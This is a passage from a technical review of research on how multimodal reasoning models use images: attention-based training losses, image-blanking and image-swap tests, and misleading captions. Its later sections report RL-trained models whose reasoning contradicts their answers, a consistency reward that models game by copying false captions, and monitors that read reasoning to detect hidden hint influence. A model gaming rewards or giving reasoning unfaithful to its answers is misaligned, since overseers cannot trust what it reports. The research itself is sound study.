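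Even a real gain in mathematics may not necessarily come from better visual perception. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) reports a similar experiment that strengthened selected attention heads in R1-OneVision and other reasoning models. In most settings, strengthening only the heads associated with reasoning produced the gains in mathematics, and strengthening only those associated with perception had more effect on visual tasks. Luo and colleagues tested the inference-time shift on three benchmarks, all of them mathematical.

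### AVAR's own caption-bridged traces

The strongest evidence that training on caption-based traces can change a model's visual attention comes from AVAR's training data. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 30,600 traces written from captions without access to the images, and its visual attention score rose from 7.5 to 10.1. That score is just inside the range for ReVisual-R1, which had a text-only cold start.

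The published prompts show how the traces were made. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to act as "the problem solver's eyes" and describe the picture in enough detail for a reader to redraw it, without considering the question. Qwen3-235B then solved the problem from this description. Qwen3-32B received the description and the solution, and rewrote the solution so that readers could not tell it came from text. In the prompt's examples, "According to info, there's triangle ABC" becomes "Focusing on the left side, we see triangle ABC", and "B is at (0,0)" becomes "Reviewing the axes, point B is marked at (0,0)".

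The paper gives "look back at the triangle" and "check the image again" as typical insertions, and credits such phrases with keeping the student's attention on the picture. If this is right, the wording of a trace matters as well as its source. But Yang and colleagues had similarly rewritten R1-OneVision's traces, using prompts to replace "based on the caption" with "the image shows" or "as seen in the image". Both datasets present the solver as looking at a picture, but AVAR's phrases also direct attention to a named part of the picture, often for a second time.

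The two datasets differ in many other ways. Yang and colleagues built their descriptions with GPT-4o, an object detector and a text reader, and had DeepSeek-R1 solve the problems. AVAR's descriptions may be more complete, in which case the solutions would mention more details that the student can predict only from the picture. Luo and colleagues also made 20 training passes over their traces, for a total of 612,000 examples. That is about four times as many as R1-OneVision was trained on, though at half the learning rate. The rise to 10.1 could come from any of these differences, since Luo and colleagues didn't train a student without the inserted phrases.

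Evidence on whether such phrases direct attention to the image is mixed. Jian and colleagues saw attention to the image rise after them, and Qian and colleagues did not. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) also cites work by Shi and colleagues as showing that a self-reflective phrase does not make a model attend to the image again. Jin and colleagues found that the reasoning model QVQ-72B-Preview wrote noticeably more checks on the image than Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which is not a reasoning model. Yet QVQ lost only 2.2 points when Sun and colleagues removed the image halfway through its reasoning.

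If Luo and colleagues did average over the question's tokens, the phrases could only have raised the score by changing the weights during training, so that the model attends more to the picture from the start. They could not have raised it by prompting the model to attend to the picture again, because the model processes the question before it writes the phrases.

A published solution by the finished AVAR model shows that a written check of the image can be unnecessary. The problem shows seven equal circles inside a larger one. The model first states that six circles surround a central one and touch it, then writes "check the image again" before working out the large circle's radius. The arrangement it has just described is already enough to show that this radius is three times that of a small circle. Later the model writes "let me look more carefully at the shading", and this time it does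 need the image, because the text has not established which regions are grey.

### Training attention directly

Luo and colleagues next added two terms to the fine-tuning loss that act on attention itself:

loss = L_LM + α · L_img + β · L_sys

L_img = − average over layers and heads of log(ā_img)

L_sys = average over layers and heads of log(ā_sys + ε)

L_LM is the ordinary loss on the trace text. In each head, ā_img is the average attention weight from the query tokens to a visual token, and ā_sys is the average weight to a system-prompt token. The constant ε, set to one millionth, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The team set α and β to 0.15 and applied the terms in every layer. With this loss, the visual attention score rose from 10.1 to 13.8.

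The rise in the visual attention score mainly shows that the optimiser worked. Because α and β are equal, the two loss terms sum to −0.15 times the average logarithm of ā_img / ā_sys. The visual attention score uses the same ratio, apart from a constant for the number of tokens. Doubling that ratio in every head lowers the loss by 0.15 × ln 2, or about 0.10 nats, even if the model predicts the trace no better. In the invented trace from the first section, ignoring the picture added only 0.06 nats per token to the ordinary loss. A term of this size can therefore change attention substantially without necessarily helping the model read anything.

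Accuracy is the more informative result. With the same training data, adding the attention terms raised the average over seven benchmarks from 51.0 to 52.6. MMStar rose by 1.7 points and HallusionBench by 1.9, which suggests some benefit to perception. The largest gain, 3.1 points, was on the knowledge-heavy MMMU. On the vision-only version of MathVerse, the attention terms added 0.5 points; the 2.9-point gain cited in the paper is measured from the untrained base model. On a second base model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, AVAR's traces raised the average by 6.0 points and the attention terms added another 0.8.

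The team did not test the two terms separately, so the improvement could come from more attention to the picture, less attention to the system prompt, or both. A reward for attention during reinforcement learning later raised the score further.

### High attention with worse perception

OVR provides a direct check on whether a high visual attention score means better use of the picture. Its cold-start version is in the highest group, above 15. Wei and colleagues tested the same version on benchmarks of perception and found that several scores had fallen:

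| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After the text-only cold start |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 69.3 | 63.1 |
| BLINK | 53.7 | 51.5 |
| MM-Vet | 63.9 | 61.8 |
| MMBench, English | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| MMStar | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| HallusionBench | 49.0 | 55.0 |

The losses are largest on simple questions about photographs. Accuracy on POPE depends almost entirely on the image, as the earlier test with black pictures showed. The score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell by 6.2 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that the cold start impaired perception, and suggest that the large amount of text shifted the model's output away from what such tests require. Luo and colleagues measured OVR's attention on MathVista, not on these photographs, so their results cannot be directly compared with these losses. The model might also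 perceive images as well as before but reason incorrectly about them.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that multimodal models consistently give high attention weights to certain visual tokens that are irrelevant to the text. The visual attention score counts these weights in full, so in the triangle problem, attention to a blank corner of the diagram raises the score as much as attention to the label 13. AVAR's loss also treats the two alike.

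Training on text may increase this kind of attention. *RAR* attributes it to text-dominated supervision, which leads some heads to favour background regions with little meaning. If a text-only cold start has this effect, it could raise the visual attention score while making the image less useful to the model. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues report which visual tokens gained attention in OVR.

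A model can attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. *InCue* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's attention towards the relevant part of a picture while the model answers. When the target was very small, the visual tokens had already lost the detail, so more attention to them barely helped. In other failures, the model answered from what is usually true, assuming that a fire hydrant was red or a tablecloth white. When the model was initially confident in a wrong answer, steering raised its support for the correct option, but often not by enough to change the answer.

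## Replacing the image before and after fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Changing the picture tests a model's reliance on it more directly than measuring attention does. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this test on six models before and after fine-tuning them on reasoning traces. In 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the answer depended less on the picture after fine-tuning. This is fairly direct evidence that something changes during this training, but the measured dependence also falls when a model gets better at using facts already stated in its reasoning. The traces also came from a model that could see the pictures, rather than from captions alone.

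### How the measure works

Sinha and colleagues start with a picture, a question q and a written rationale of T tokens, r₁ to r_T. After each token of the rationale, they calculate how probable the correct answer is at that point. For an answer of K tokens, y₁ to y_K, they average the probabilities of the tokens:

ℓₜ = (1/K) · Σₖ p(yₖ | picture, q, r₁ … rₜ, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

They then replace the picture with an image of zeros of the same size, keep the question and the reasoning so far, and calculate the same quantity again, here written ℓₜ⁰. Visual dependence is the average change in its logarithm:

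visual dependence = (1/T) · Σₜ (log ℓₜ − log ℓₜ⁰)

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.97 means the picture makes the correct answer about 2.6 times as probable on average, and 0.60 means about 1.8 times. Zero means the picture makes no difference. This score measures only the probability of the correct answer, whereas the Hellinger distance that Jian and colleagues used compares the probabilities of every possible next token.

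Scores on different datasets are not comparable. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses evenly without the picture gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, so the picture can add at most ln 2, or 0.69, to that answer's log-probability. The height of a bar in a chart is much harder to guess, so the score can be higher.

### Dependence and accuracy in six models

The team fine-tuned the models on 15,000 chart questions from ChartQA, 10,000 questions from CLEVR and 1,500 mixed visual perception questions from CV-Bench. They trained every part of each model, including the image encoder, for up to five passes over the data. The table compares the base models, prompted to reason step by step, with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning on traces.

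| Dataset | Model | Dependence, base | Dependence, fine-tuned | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.06 | 0.62 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| ChartQA | InternVL3.5-4B | 0.72 | 0.59 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| ChartQA | Gemma-3-4B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 74.6 | 80.4 |
| ChartQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.97 | 0.60 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
| ChartQA | InternVL3.5-8B | 0.76 | 0.51 | 83.4 | 91.1 |
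| ChartQA | Gemma-3-12B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 78.5 | 89.5 |
| CLEVR | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 80.2 | 84.2 |
| CLEVR | InternVL3.5-4B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| CLEVR | Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.45 | 72.9 | 79.8 |
| CLEVR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.52 | 0.35 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| CLEVR | InternVL3.5-8B | 0.59 | −0.03 | 86.7 | 82.1 |
| CLEVR | Gemma-3-12B | 0.58 | 0.11 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| CV-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.21 | 0.32 | 60.7 | 79.5 |
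| CV-Bench | InternVL3.5-4B | 0.18 | −0.02 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| CV-Bench | Gemma-3-4B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62.6 | 66.9 |
| CV-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.33 | 67.0 | 79.5 |
| CV-Bench | InternVL3.5-8B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 73.3 | 75.9 |
| CV-Bench | Gemma-3-12B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 74.9 | 75.5 |

Dependence fell mostly in the larger model of each family. In those three models, it fell on every dataset, and the average dropped from 0.68 to 0.38. All three rises were in the smaller models, whose average barely changed (0.44 to 0.46). Two of the falls, both in Gemma-3-4B, were 0.03 or less, which is close to the variation between training runs.

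The largest rise, from 0.06 to 0.62 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ChartQA, is weak evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen reliance on the image, because the starting value is implausibly low. The base model answered 78.4 per cent of the chart questions correctly, which it could hardly have done without reading the charts. Either the 0.06 is a mistake or the score fails to measure most of the model's use of the charts.

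In 12 of the 18 combinations, accuracy rose while dependence fell. For example, InternVL3.5-8B gained almost 8 points on ChartQA while its dependence dropped from 0.76 to 0.51. If fine-tuning also made the correct answer more probable with the original image, it must have increased that probability even more with the blank image. The fine-tuned models therefore probably learned to get more of the answer from the question and the rationale.

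The two largest falls in dependence, in InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B on CLEVR, look more worrying because these models also lost 4.6 and 3.4 points of accuracy there. CLEVR's questions about computer-drawn scenes offer few clues in their wording, so weaker use of the image could explain both changes. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost a third of its dependence on CLEVR with almost no change in accuracy.

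### When the reasoning already contains the answer

A model can use the image and still score low, because the test leaves the reasoning in place. Suppose a question asks how much taller one bar is than another, and a rationale has four steps of equal length. The first two read the heights from the chart, the third subtracts them and the fourth states the result. During the first half, the chart adds 1.5 to the log-probability of the answer. During the second half, the base model gives the answer a probability of 0.90 with the chart and 0.55 with a blank image, perhaps because the blank contradicts the text. That is a difference of 0.49 in log-probability, so the average over the whole rationale is about 1.0. Fine-tuning then makes the model rely more on the rationale, so that it gives the answer a probability of 0.95 with either image in the second half. The score falls to 0.75, although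 the model depends on the chart as much as before until the heights are in the text.

The traces in this study encouraged that kind of learning. The team kept a trace only if its last line contained the correct answer, so a student model could get the final answer right in training by copying it from that line. Replacing the image with a blank one should not worsen a well-trained student's predictions in the later part of such a trace.

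It is also unclear whether both measurements used the same rationales. The formula uses the annotated rationale, which would give the base model and the student identical text. But Sinha and colleagues say the results cover the "think span", which their appendix defines as reasoning the model generates. If each model used its own reasoning, a student that had learned to state more of what it saw would score lower for that reason alone. If both used the annotated text, the student had an advantage because it had trained on text in that style. The appendix describes annotating only the training questions, so the students may have seen the test rationales, with their answers, up to five times.

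*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model stops needing the picture once it has written down what the picture shows. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to count objects of a given colour in one quarter of a computer-drawn scene. The team blocked the model's attention to the visual tokens from a chosen point in its response onwards, but kept everything it had computed earlier. Accuracy fell by 16.7 points when they did this just before the model wrote the first colour it needed, but did not change when they did it after the model had written enough to determine the count.

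Osaka and colleagues also replaced the stored vectors for the picture with those of a recoloured scene. This shifted the model's answers towards the count in the new scene if done before the model had written the colours, but not if done afterwards. The length of the text does not explain the pattern. Blocking the picture had almost no effect when an earlier reply in the conversation had listed the objects with their colours, but it did have an effect when a reply of equal length had listed only their shapes. Osaka and colleagues caution that by the later point the model may also have settled on an answer, so writing the colours may not be what removed the need for the picture.

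Results on ordinary photographs and diagrams are similar. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) deleted the stored visual tokens at different points while models reasoned step by step. Deleting them early clearly lowered accuracy, but deleting them after about 200 generated tokens had almost no effect. A separate language model that read only the question and the reasoning was nearly as accurate as the vision-language models on most benchmarks. It may sometimes have just found the conclusion in the text, but a student model could do the same in the blank-image test.

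Reading from the rationale therefore explains a moderate fall well. It explains InternVL3.5-8B's score of −0.03 on CLEVR less well, because if the image helped in the early steps, the average should have stayed above zero. The model still answered 82.1 per cent of the questions correctly, so it was presumably using the images. The writer of the rationales knew the answers and may have given them away early, which could explain the score.

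Another possible cause is the wording of the test. To measure how early a model commits to an answer, the team inserts "Therefore the answer is" before calculating the answer's probability, but the formula for visual dependence omits this phrase. If the actual calculation also omitted it, the test measured how likely the model was to stop mid-step and give the answer. A student that had learned to finish its steps first would rarely do this, with or without the image.

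Dependence also fell after fine-tuning in all six combinations that the team tested with a blurred copy of the picture instead of zeros, so the fall is not specific to blank images. Blurring should leave the colours and positions of CLEVR's objects fairly clear, but it affected the base models about as much as blanking did. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, dependence was 0.55 with blurring and 0.52 with zeros. The measure may therefore partly reflect how models respond to any unusual picture.

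### Early commitment and where attention falls

Sinha and colleagues attribute poor step-by-step reasoning partly to *early answer commitment*, in which a model settles on an answer and then writes its reasoning around it. To measure this, they average the log-probability of the correct answer over the rationale, starting before its first token, and subtract the log-probability of a meaningless padding token. A high score means the model was confident in the answer early. The published scores all lie between 0 and 1, although a plausible answer should be far more probable than padding, so the team presumably rescaled them. If they also rescaled the visual dependence scores, those scores can't be converted to factors such as 2.6, but they still fell.

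Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on early commitment. In the models' own reasoning, the early commitment score rose in nine combinations and fell in nine. On CV-Bench, the score fell for all six models, while visual dependence fell for five. Early commitment therefore can't be the general reason visual dependence declined.

Early confidence is also not necessarily a fault. The score tracks the correct answer, so a model that immediately reads a bar correctly looks as premature as one that guesses well. In experiments by Osaka and colleagues, models that answered directly needed access to the picture while they processed the question, but blocking it afterwards did not hurt their performance. A model can thus take what it needs from the picture before it starts writing.

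In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) calculated the probability that 18 models gave each answer option after every reasoning step. The models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few. On MathVerse, however, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as they worked through more steps, while the accuracy of ordinary instruction-tuned models changed little. Training on reasoning can therefore make the later steps more useful, at least in mathematics.

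Sinha and colleagues also compare attention to the picture in the answer with attention to it in the reasoning:

answer-to-reasoning ratio = (attention to visual tokens, summed over the answer) / (attention to visual tokens, summed over the reasoning)

They interpret a low ratio as a sign that the model looks at the picture while it reasons. But both quantities are sums, so writing more reasoning is enough to lower the ratio. On CV-Bench, the ratio for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 0.296 to 0.113 after ordinary fine-tuning. This looks like an improvement, but the model's visual dependence, measured by the effect of blanking the picture, halved. The other two larger models changed in the same directions.

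### Two added losses and a hidden-region test

To counter both problems, Sinha and colleagues add two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss and call the result Attentive-CoT:

delay term = average over the first half of the rationale of log(1 + πₜ / π_ans)

attention term = − average over the rationale of log Aₜ

Here πₜ is the probability that the next token at position t is the first token of the correct answer, and π_ans is the probability of that token where the answer begins. Aₜ is the share of attention on the visual tokens. The attention term resembles the one that Luo and colleagues used for AVAR, but has a much larger weight. Doubling the image's share of attention lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

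The delay term can penalize reading the picture. If the question is about the height of a bar and the first step gives it as 40, 40 is both the correct next token and the first token of the answer. The ordinary loss raises its probability at that point, while the delay term lowers it. It is also one of the few tokens in the trace that depend on the picture.

Adding both terms still produced higher visual dependence than ordinary fine-tuning in 17 of 18 combinations. Visual dependence averaged 0.56 across all 18 for the base models, 0.42 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.56 with the added terms. Attentive-CoT thus roughly restored the original average, but nine combinations remained below their base model.

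The team tested the two terms separately only for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CLEVR:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Early commitment | Answer-to-reasoning ratio | Visual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2 | 0.897 | 0.386 | 0.41 |
| With the delay term | 84.7 | 0.686 | 0.314 | 0.42 |
| With the attention term | 85.6 | 0.752 | 0.244 | 0.43 |
| With both | 86.5 | 0.643 | 0.230 | 0.43 |

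Both terms had large effects on the quantities they were designed to change but barely affected visual dependence, which stayed below the base model's 0.49. Accuracy still rose by 2.3 points, so the gain probably did not come from greater reliance on the image.

In a final test, the team masked by hand only the part of each image needed to answer the question. They used 350 CLEVR questions and 150 ChartQA questions that all the trained models had answered correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning, masking reduced confidence in the original answer by 28.1 points on CLEVR and 15.6 on ChartQA. With the added terms, it reduced confidence by 59.9 and 44.2 points.

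This result is better evidence than attention weights that Attentive-CoT ties answers to the relevant part of the picture. The small drop after ordinary fine-tuning also suggests that those students could often give the same answer when the evidence for it was hidden. But the team did not test the base models, so the result can't show whether fine-tuning had weakened the students' reliance on the hidden region. The team also doesn't say whether the models produced new reasoning about the masked picture or kept their earlier reasoning, which might already have described the hidden part.

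### How far the result applies to caption-bridged traces

GPT-5 mini, which accepts images, wrote the training traces from the picture itself rather than a caption, along with the question and the correct answer. A second copy of the model checked each trace against the picture and revised it where necessary. The team then removed traces with fewer than three or more than eight steps, and two researchers checked a random sample of 1,000.

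If the fall in dependence is real, it can happen even when the writer of the traces saw every picture, so captions can't be its only cause. The experiment doesn't show whether captions would make it worse. If the dilution argument is right, the effect should be larger for DeepSeek-R1's long solutions than for traces of three to eight short steps. But longer solutions would also tend to lower a student's average score even if it read the picture equally well. The team also fine-tuned models on answers alone but did not report their visual dependence, so the fall could come from fine-tuning on these datasets rather than from the traces.

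The team also trained students on traces in the LLaVA-CoT format, which summarise the problem and caption the picture before reasoning about it, and so come a little closer to traces written from captions. These students had lower visual dependence than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones in 16 of 18 combinations. A caption early in the trace gives the model more to work from when the picture is gone, so visual dependence should be lower even if the students read pictures equally well. But their accuracy was also lower in 17 combinations, which a harmless shift from picture to text would not explain.

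Much of this ambiguity can be avoided by swapping in an image that makes the earlier reasoning wrong. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about one picture, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and replaced the picture with a very similar one that had a different answer. A model that relied on its earlier text would now answer incorrectly. Across 800 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.6 per cent on the second pictures without the swap and 29.4 per cent with it. OpenVLThinker-7B, which is derived from that model, scored 50.4 and 28.6 per cent.

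OpenVLThinker's drop was 2.5 points larger, mostly because its normal score was higher. After the swap, the two models were less than 1 point apart. This gives little sign that its training did extra harm, and OpenVLThinker is only indirectly a product of traces written from captions. VL-Rethinker-7B, another reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, dropped much more, from 56.8 to 27.5.

A model could fail this test and still be able to read the new picture. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's score fell from 88.8 to 34.1 per cent when it continued its own reasoning after the swap. When Shi and colleagues ended its turn and added a user message asking it to check the picture again, its score recovered to 85.4 per cent, even though the mistaken reasoning was still in its context.

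## Misleading captions as a test of what the model trusts

Shi and colleagues changed the picture and kept the model's earlier reasoning. The opposite test keeps the picture and adds a false statement about it, to see which of the two the model's answer follows. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on five reasoning models developed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. False text lowered the accuracy of all five, but the results don't show that caption-bridged traces made them more vulnerable. Vision-R1 is the only one known to have had a cold start on such traces, and it did worse than the other models on some measures and better on others.

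### The questions and the false text

Most of the questions are about where things are in photographs. 3DSRBench covers height, location and orientation in three dimensions, and CV-Bench adds counting and depth. Spatial-MM has about 2,000 questions on the positions of objects and about 310 that take at least two steps. WhatsUp has questions about where one object is relative to another. Zhao and colleagues also used three general benchmarks, including V*-Bench, which tests fine visual detail.

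The test paired each question with a wrong answer and text that implied it. If a picture showed three chairs, the *false caption* before the question might be "This is an image with five chairs." For *false reasoning*, a similar sentence was inserted at the start of the model's own reasoning, and the model continued from there. Other versions added a phrase of doubt, such as "but I could be wrong".

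The empty caption "This is an image," used as a control for the effect of extra text, barely changed accuracy, while captions containing the correct answer raised it substantially. The models were therefore responding to what the captions said.

### Training of the five models

| Model | Training after Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|
| Vision-R1 | Cold start on about 200,000 caption-bridged traces, then GRPO |
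| VLAA-Thinker | Probably GRPO alone |
| Video-R1 | Cold start on 165,000 traces, then a version of GRPO for images and video |
| SpaceR | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on spatial questions about video |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | Reinforcement learning that ties reasoning steps to coordinates in the picture |

Zhao and colleagues say VLAA-Thinker was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That may describe the project's experiments better than the released model, since Chen, Tu and colleagues got much worse results when they fine-tuned on traces before GRPO.

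### Accuracy without false text

None of the five models beats the base model's average of 72.4 per cent on the first five tests in the table. Vision-R1 averages 69.2 per cent.

| Model | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench | Spatial-MM, objects | Spatial-MM, multi-step | WhatsUp | V*-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 55.3 | 78.6 | 70.0 | 61.2 | 96.9 | 78.5 |
| Vision-R1 | 54.2 | 73.8 | 68.7 | 54.4 | 95.0 | 80.6 |
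| VLAA-Thinker | 57.6 | 77.0 | 71.4 | 58.3 | 97.4 | 63.4 |
| Video-R1 | 56.6 | 72.7 | 69.5 | 50.2 | 94.6 | 54.5 |
| SpaceR | 56.7 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 54.4 | 96.8 | 59.2 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 53.3 | 82.3 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 94.4 | 77.0 |

V*-Bench tests small visual details, so a model that relies less on the image should do badly on it, yet Vision-R1 has the highest score. VLAA-Thinker, which probably never trained on traces, scores 15 points below the base model. Vision-R1 leads the base model by only four of 191 questions, and a difference in image resolution could affect the results. Still, they don't support the idea that caption-bridged traces weakened Vision-R1's use of images.

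### Accuracy with false text

False captions and false reasoning both substantially lowered accuracy on the question-answering benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues plot those accuracies without listing them, but they give exact figures for a different task, in which the model draws a box around a described object. In that task, the false text placed the object on the wrong side of the picture. The team counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. They did not include ViGoRL-Spatial.

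| Model | Correct boxes without false text (%) | Overlap lost after a false caption (%) | Boxes that moved in the false direction after the caption (%) | Overlap lost after false reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 86.4 | 6 | 34 | Not tested |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4 | 13 | 32 | 11 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1 | 6 | 31 | 22 |
| Video-R1 | 49.7 | 52 | 70 | 19 |
| SpaceR | 75.6 | 39 | 57 | 80 |

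After a false caption, Vision-R1's overlap fell by about twice as large a percentage as the base model's. Much of that difference comes from Vision-R1's lower starting overlap, since the absolute losses were similar (0.065 and 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1). Its boxes also moved in the false direction slightly less often than the base model's. Video-R1 and SpaceR followed the captions far more. Of the four models tested with false reasoning, Vision-R1 lost the least.

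### Trusting the text and ignoring the picture

A model that follows a false caption may be ignoring the picture, or it may be reading the picture and trusting the caption more. Suppose a caption for the triangle from the first section gives AB as 18, while the diagram shows 13. A model that ignores the diagram will use 18 because it has no other value. A model that reads 13 correctly may also use 18 if it gives the caption more weight. Removing the caption distinguishes the two models, because the second then answers correctly while the first has to guess.

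The five models mostly behaved like the second. They answered most questions correctly without a caption, and a phrase expressing doubt often brought the probability of the correct option nearly back to normal. The phrase contains no information about the picture, so the models must have already had the visual information. (On a question with two options, a model could also recover by rejecting the caption.) But the same phrase lowered accuracy when the caption was true. The models seem to have reacted to the doubt without checking the caption against the picture.

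A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, can use the picture and still answer from the caption. Given a picture of four bananas and a caption saying there were none, it counted four in its reasoning, but then treated the question as a logic puzzle in which it should accept the caption, and answered zero. On another question, where the caption said there were two cats, it identified one as a reflection and correctly answered one.

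Of the two kinds of false text, false reasoning more closely matches what caption-bridged training might change. The student never receives the caption, but it learns to build on earlier statements in its own trace. These statements are usually reliable because developers filter traces by their final answers. The student might therefore trust a false statement in its own reasoning without becoming more likely to believe what a user says.

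### Whether Vision-R1 is easier to mislead

In one result that fits that prediction, false reasoning pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero in Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker but lowered it much less in SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial. Zhao and colleagues measured this probability at the first token each model generated. These models normally reason before choosing an option, so the measurement may not match their final answers.

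They also tested whether a model's initial probability for the correct option predicted which questions it would still get right after seeing the false text. They measured this with AUROC, which is the chance that the initial probability was higher for a question the model still got right than for one where the false text misled it. A value of 0.5 means no predictive power.

| Model | AUROC, false reasoning | AUROC, false caption |
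|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 0.945 | 0.722 |
| Video-R1 | 0.883 | 0.732 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 0.805 | 0.670 |
| Vision-R1 | 0.637 | 0.653 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 0.611 | 0.635 |

The *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker as having "brittle" confidence and the other three models as more robust. The Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker projects both produced caption-bridged data, but these results do not separate the effect of caption-bridged traces from the other differences between the models. If VLAA-Thinker was trained with GRPO alone, a cold start can't explain the brittleness the two models share. Video-R1 also had a cold start on traces, yet it is in the more robust group. The gap between the groups also nearly disappears when the captions are false.

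A single published response by Vision-R1 is more suggestive. In the false reasoning, a boat was far from some potted plants. Vision-R1 wrote "Let me read again" and then quoted a description of the picture that was not in the prompt, beginning "The boat is positioned close to the potted plants". It raised the possibility that the image contained a mistake, then correctly answered that the boat and plants were next to each other. DeepSeek-R1 was rereading an actual description when it wrote Vision-R1's training traces, and Vision-R1 appears to have learned to imitate this. The invented description was accurate, though, so Vision-R1 may well have based it on the picture.

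When Zhao and colleagues added "I'm not sure" as an answer option, Vision-R1 chose it on 0.3 per cent of questions with a false caption, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for the other four models.

### Answers that contradict the reasoning

A model can resist false text in its reasoning by giving an answer that the reasoning doesn't support. In one example, SpaceR continued from a false statement that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture and reached the same conclusion, but then gave the correct answer, "bottom right".

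Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge whether each final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it. They call this *faithfulness*, but note that it measures only consistency, not whether the reasoning caused the answer. People who checked 600 responses by SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial agreed with the judge on 91.8 per cent. The judge was somewhat strict. Of the 208 responses it called inconsistent, a majority of the human checkers considered 41 consistent.

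The models that best resisted false reasoning were also the most inconsistent, meaning that their answers contradicted their reasoning, even on questions with no false text. Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker more often followed the false reasoning to a matching wrong answer. Consistency is therefore a poor sign that a model's answer is grounded in the image. SpaceR, for example, had to contradict the text to give an answer about the apples that matched the picture. Vision-R1 may be more consistent partly because Huang, Jia and colleagues removed logically inconsistent traces from its training data, but nobody has tested this.

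Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using GRPO without a cold start to see how reinforcement learning affects consistency. The training data contained 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0.1 for a wrong answer in that format. In a second run, they added 2,100 geometry problems, which improved accuracy on most of the spatial benchmarks. A third run also included true and false text.

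Accuracy rose during training, with and without false text in the test questions, but the reasoning generally became less consistent with the final answer, which nothing in the reward prevents. These models never trained on caption-bridged traces, so the drift can occur without them. *Faithful GRPO*, by Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, reports the same trade-off on seven spatial benchmarks. Reinforcement learning often made answers more accurate while the reasoning contradicted them or described the picture poorly.

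The size of the effects in Zhao and colleagues' runs is uncertain. Changing the random seed sometimes affected the results more than changing the training data did. The judge also counted missing or cut-off answers as inconsistent, so some apparent contradictions may be formatting failures.

Rewarding an answer only if it was correct and consistent with the reasoning largely stopped the drift, but it made the models depend more on misleading text. A model can easily be consistent by repeating a statement from the prompt and answering accordingly. When the team combined this reward with captions during training, the model learned to copy the captions.

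### Reasoning that looks grounded

A careful reader of the reasoning might be able to tell whether an answer came from the picture, even if consistency can't show it. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested this in the April 2026 study whose step-by-step probabilities the previous section described. They took problems from the vision-only version of MathVerse and added a hint that named a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the user, and a third to a bribed staff member. A fourth hid it in a line of computer output.

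They sampled ten responses to each problem with the hint and ten without, and kept only problems that the model usually solved unaided. The effect of a hint is

effect = P(suggested answer, with hint) − P(suggested answer, without hint)

If a model chose option C in one of ten responses without the hint suggesting C and in six of ten with it, the effect would be 0.5. The first three hints consistently shifted answers towards the suggested option, and the professor's hint had a larger effect than the user's. The line of computer output had little effect. Since the models could usually solve these problems from the picture, the shifts again reflect trust in text more than an inability to interpret the picture.

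A second model then read the reasoning, either as a *hint monitor*, which was told about the hint and judged whether it had influenced the answer, or as a *modality monitor*, which was not told about the hint and judged whether the answer was based on the picture.

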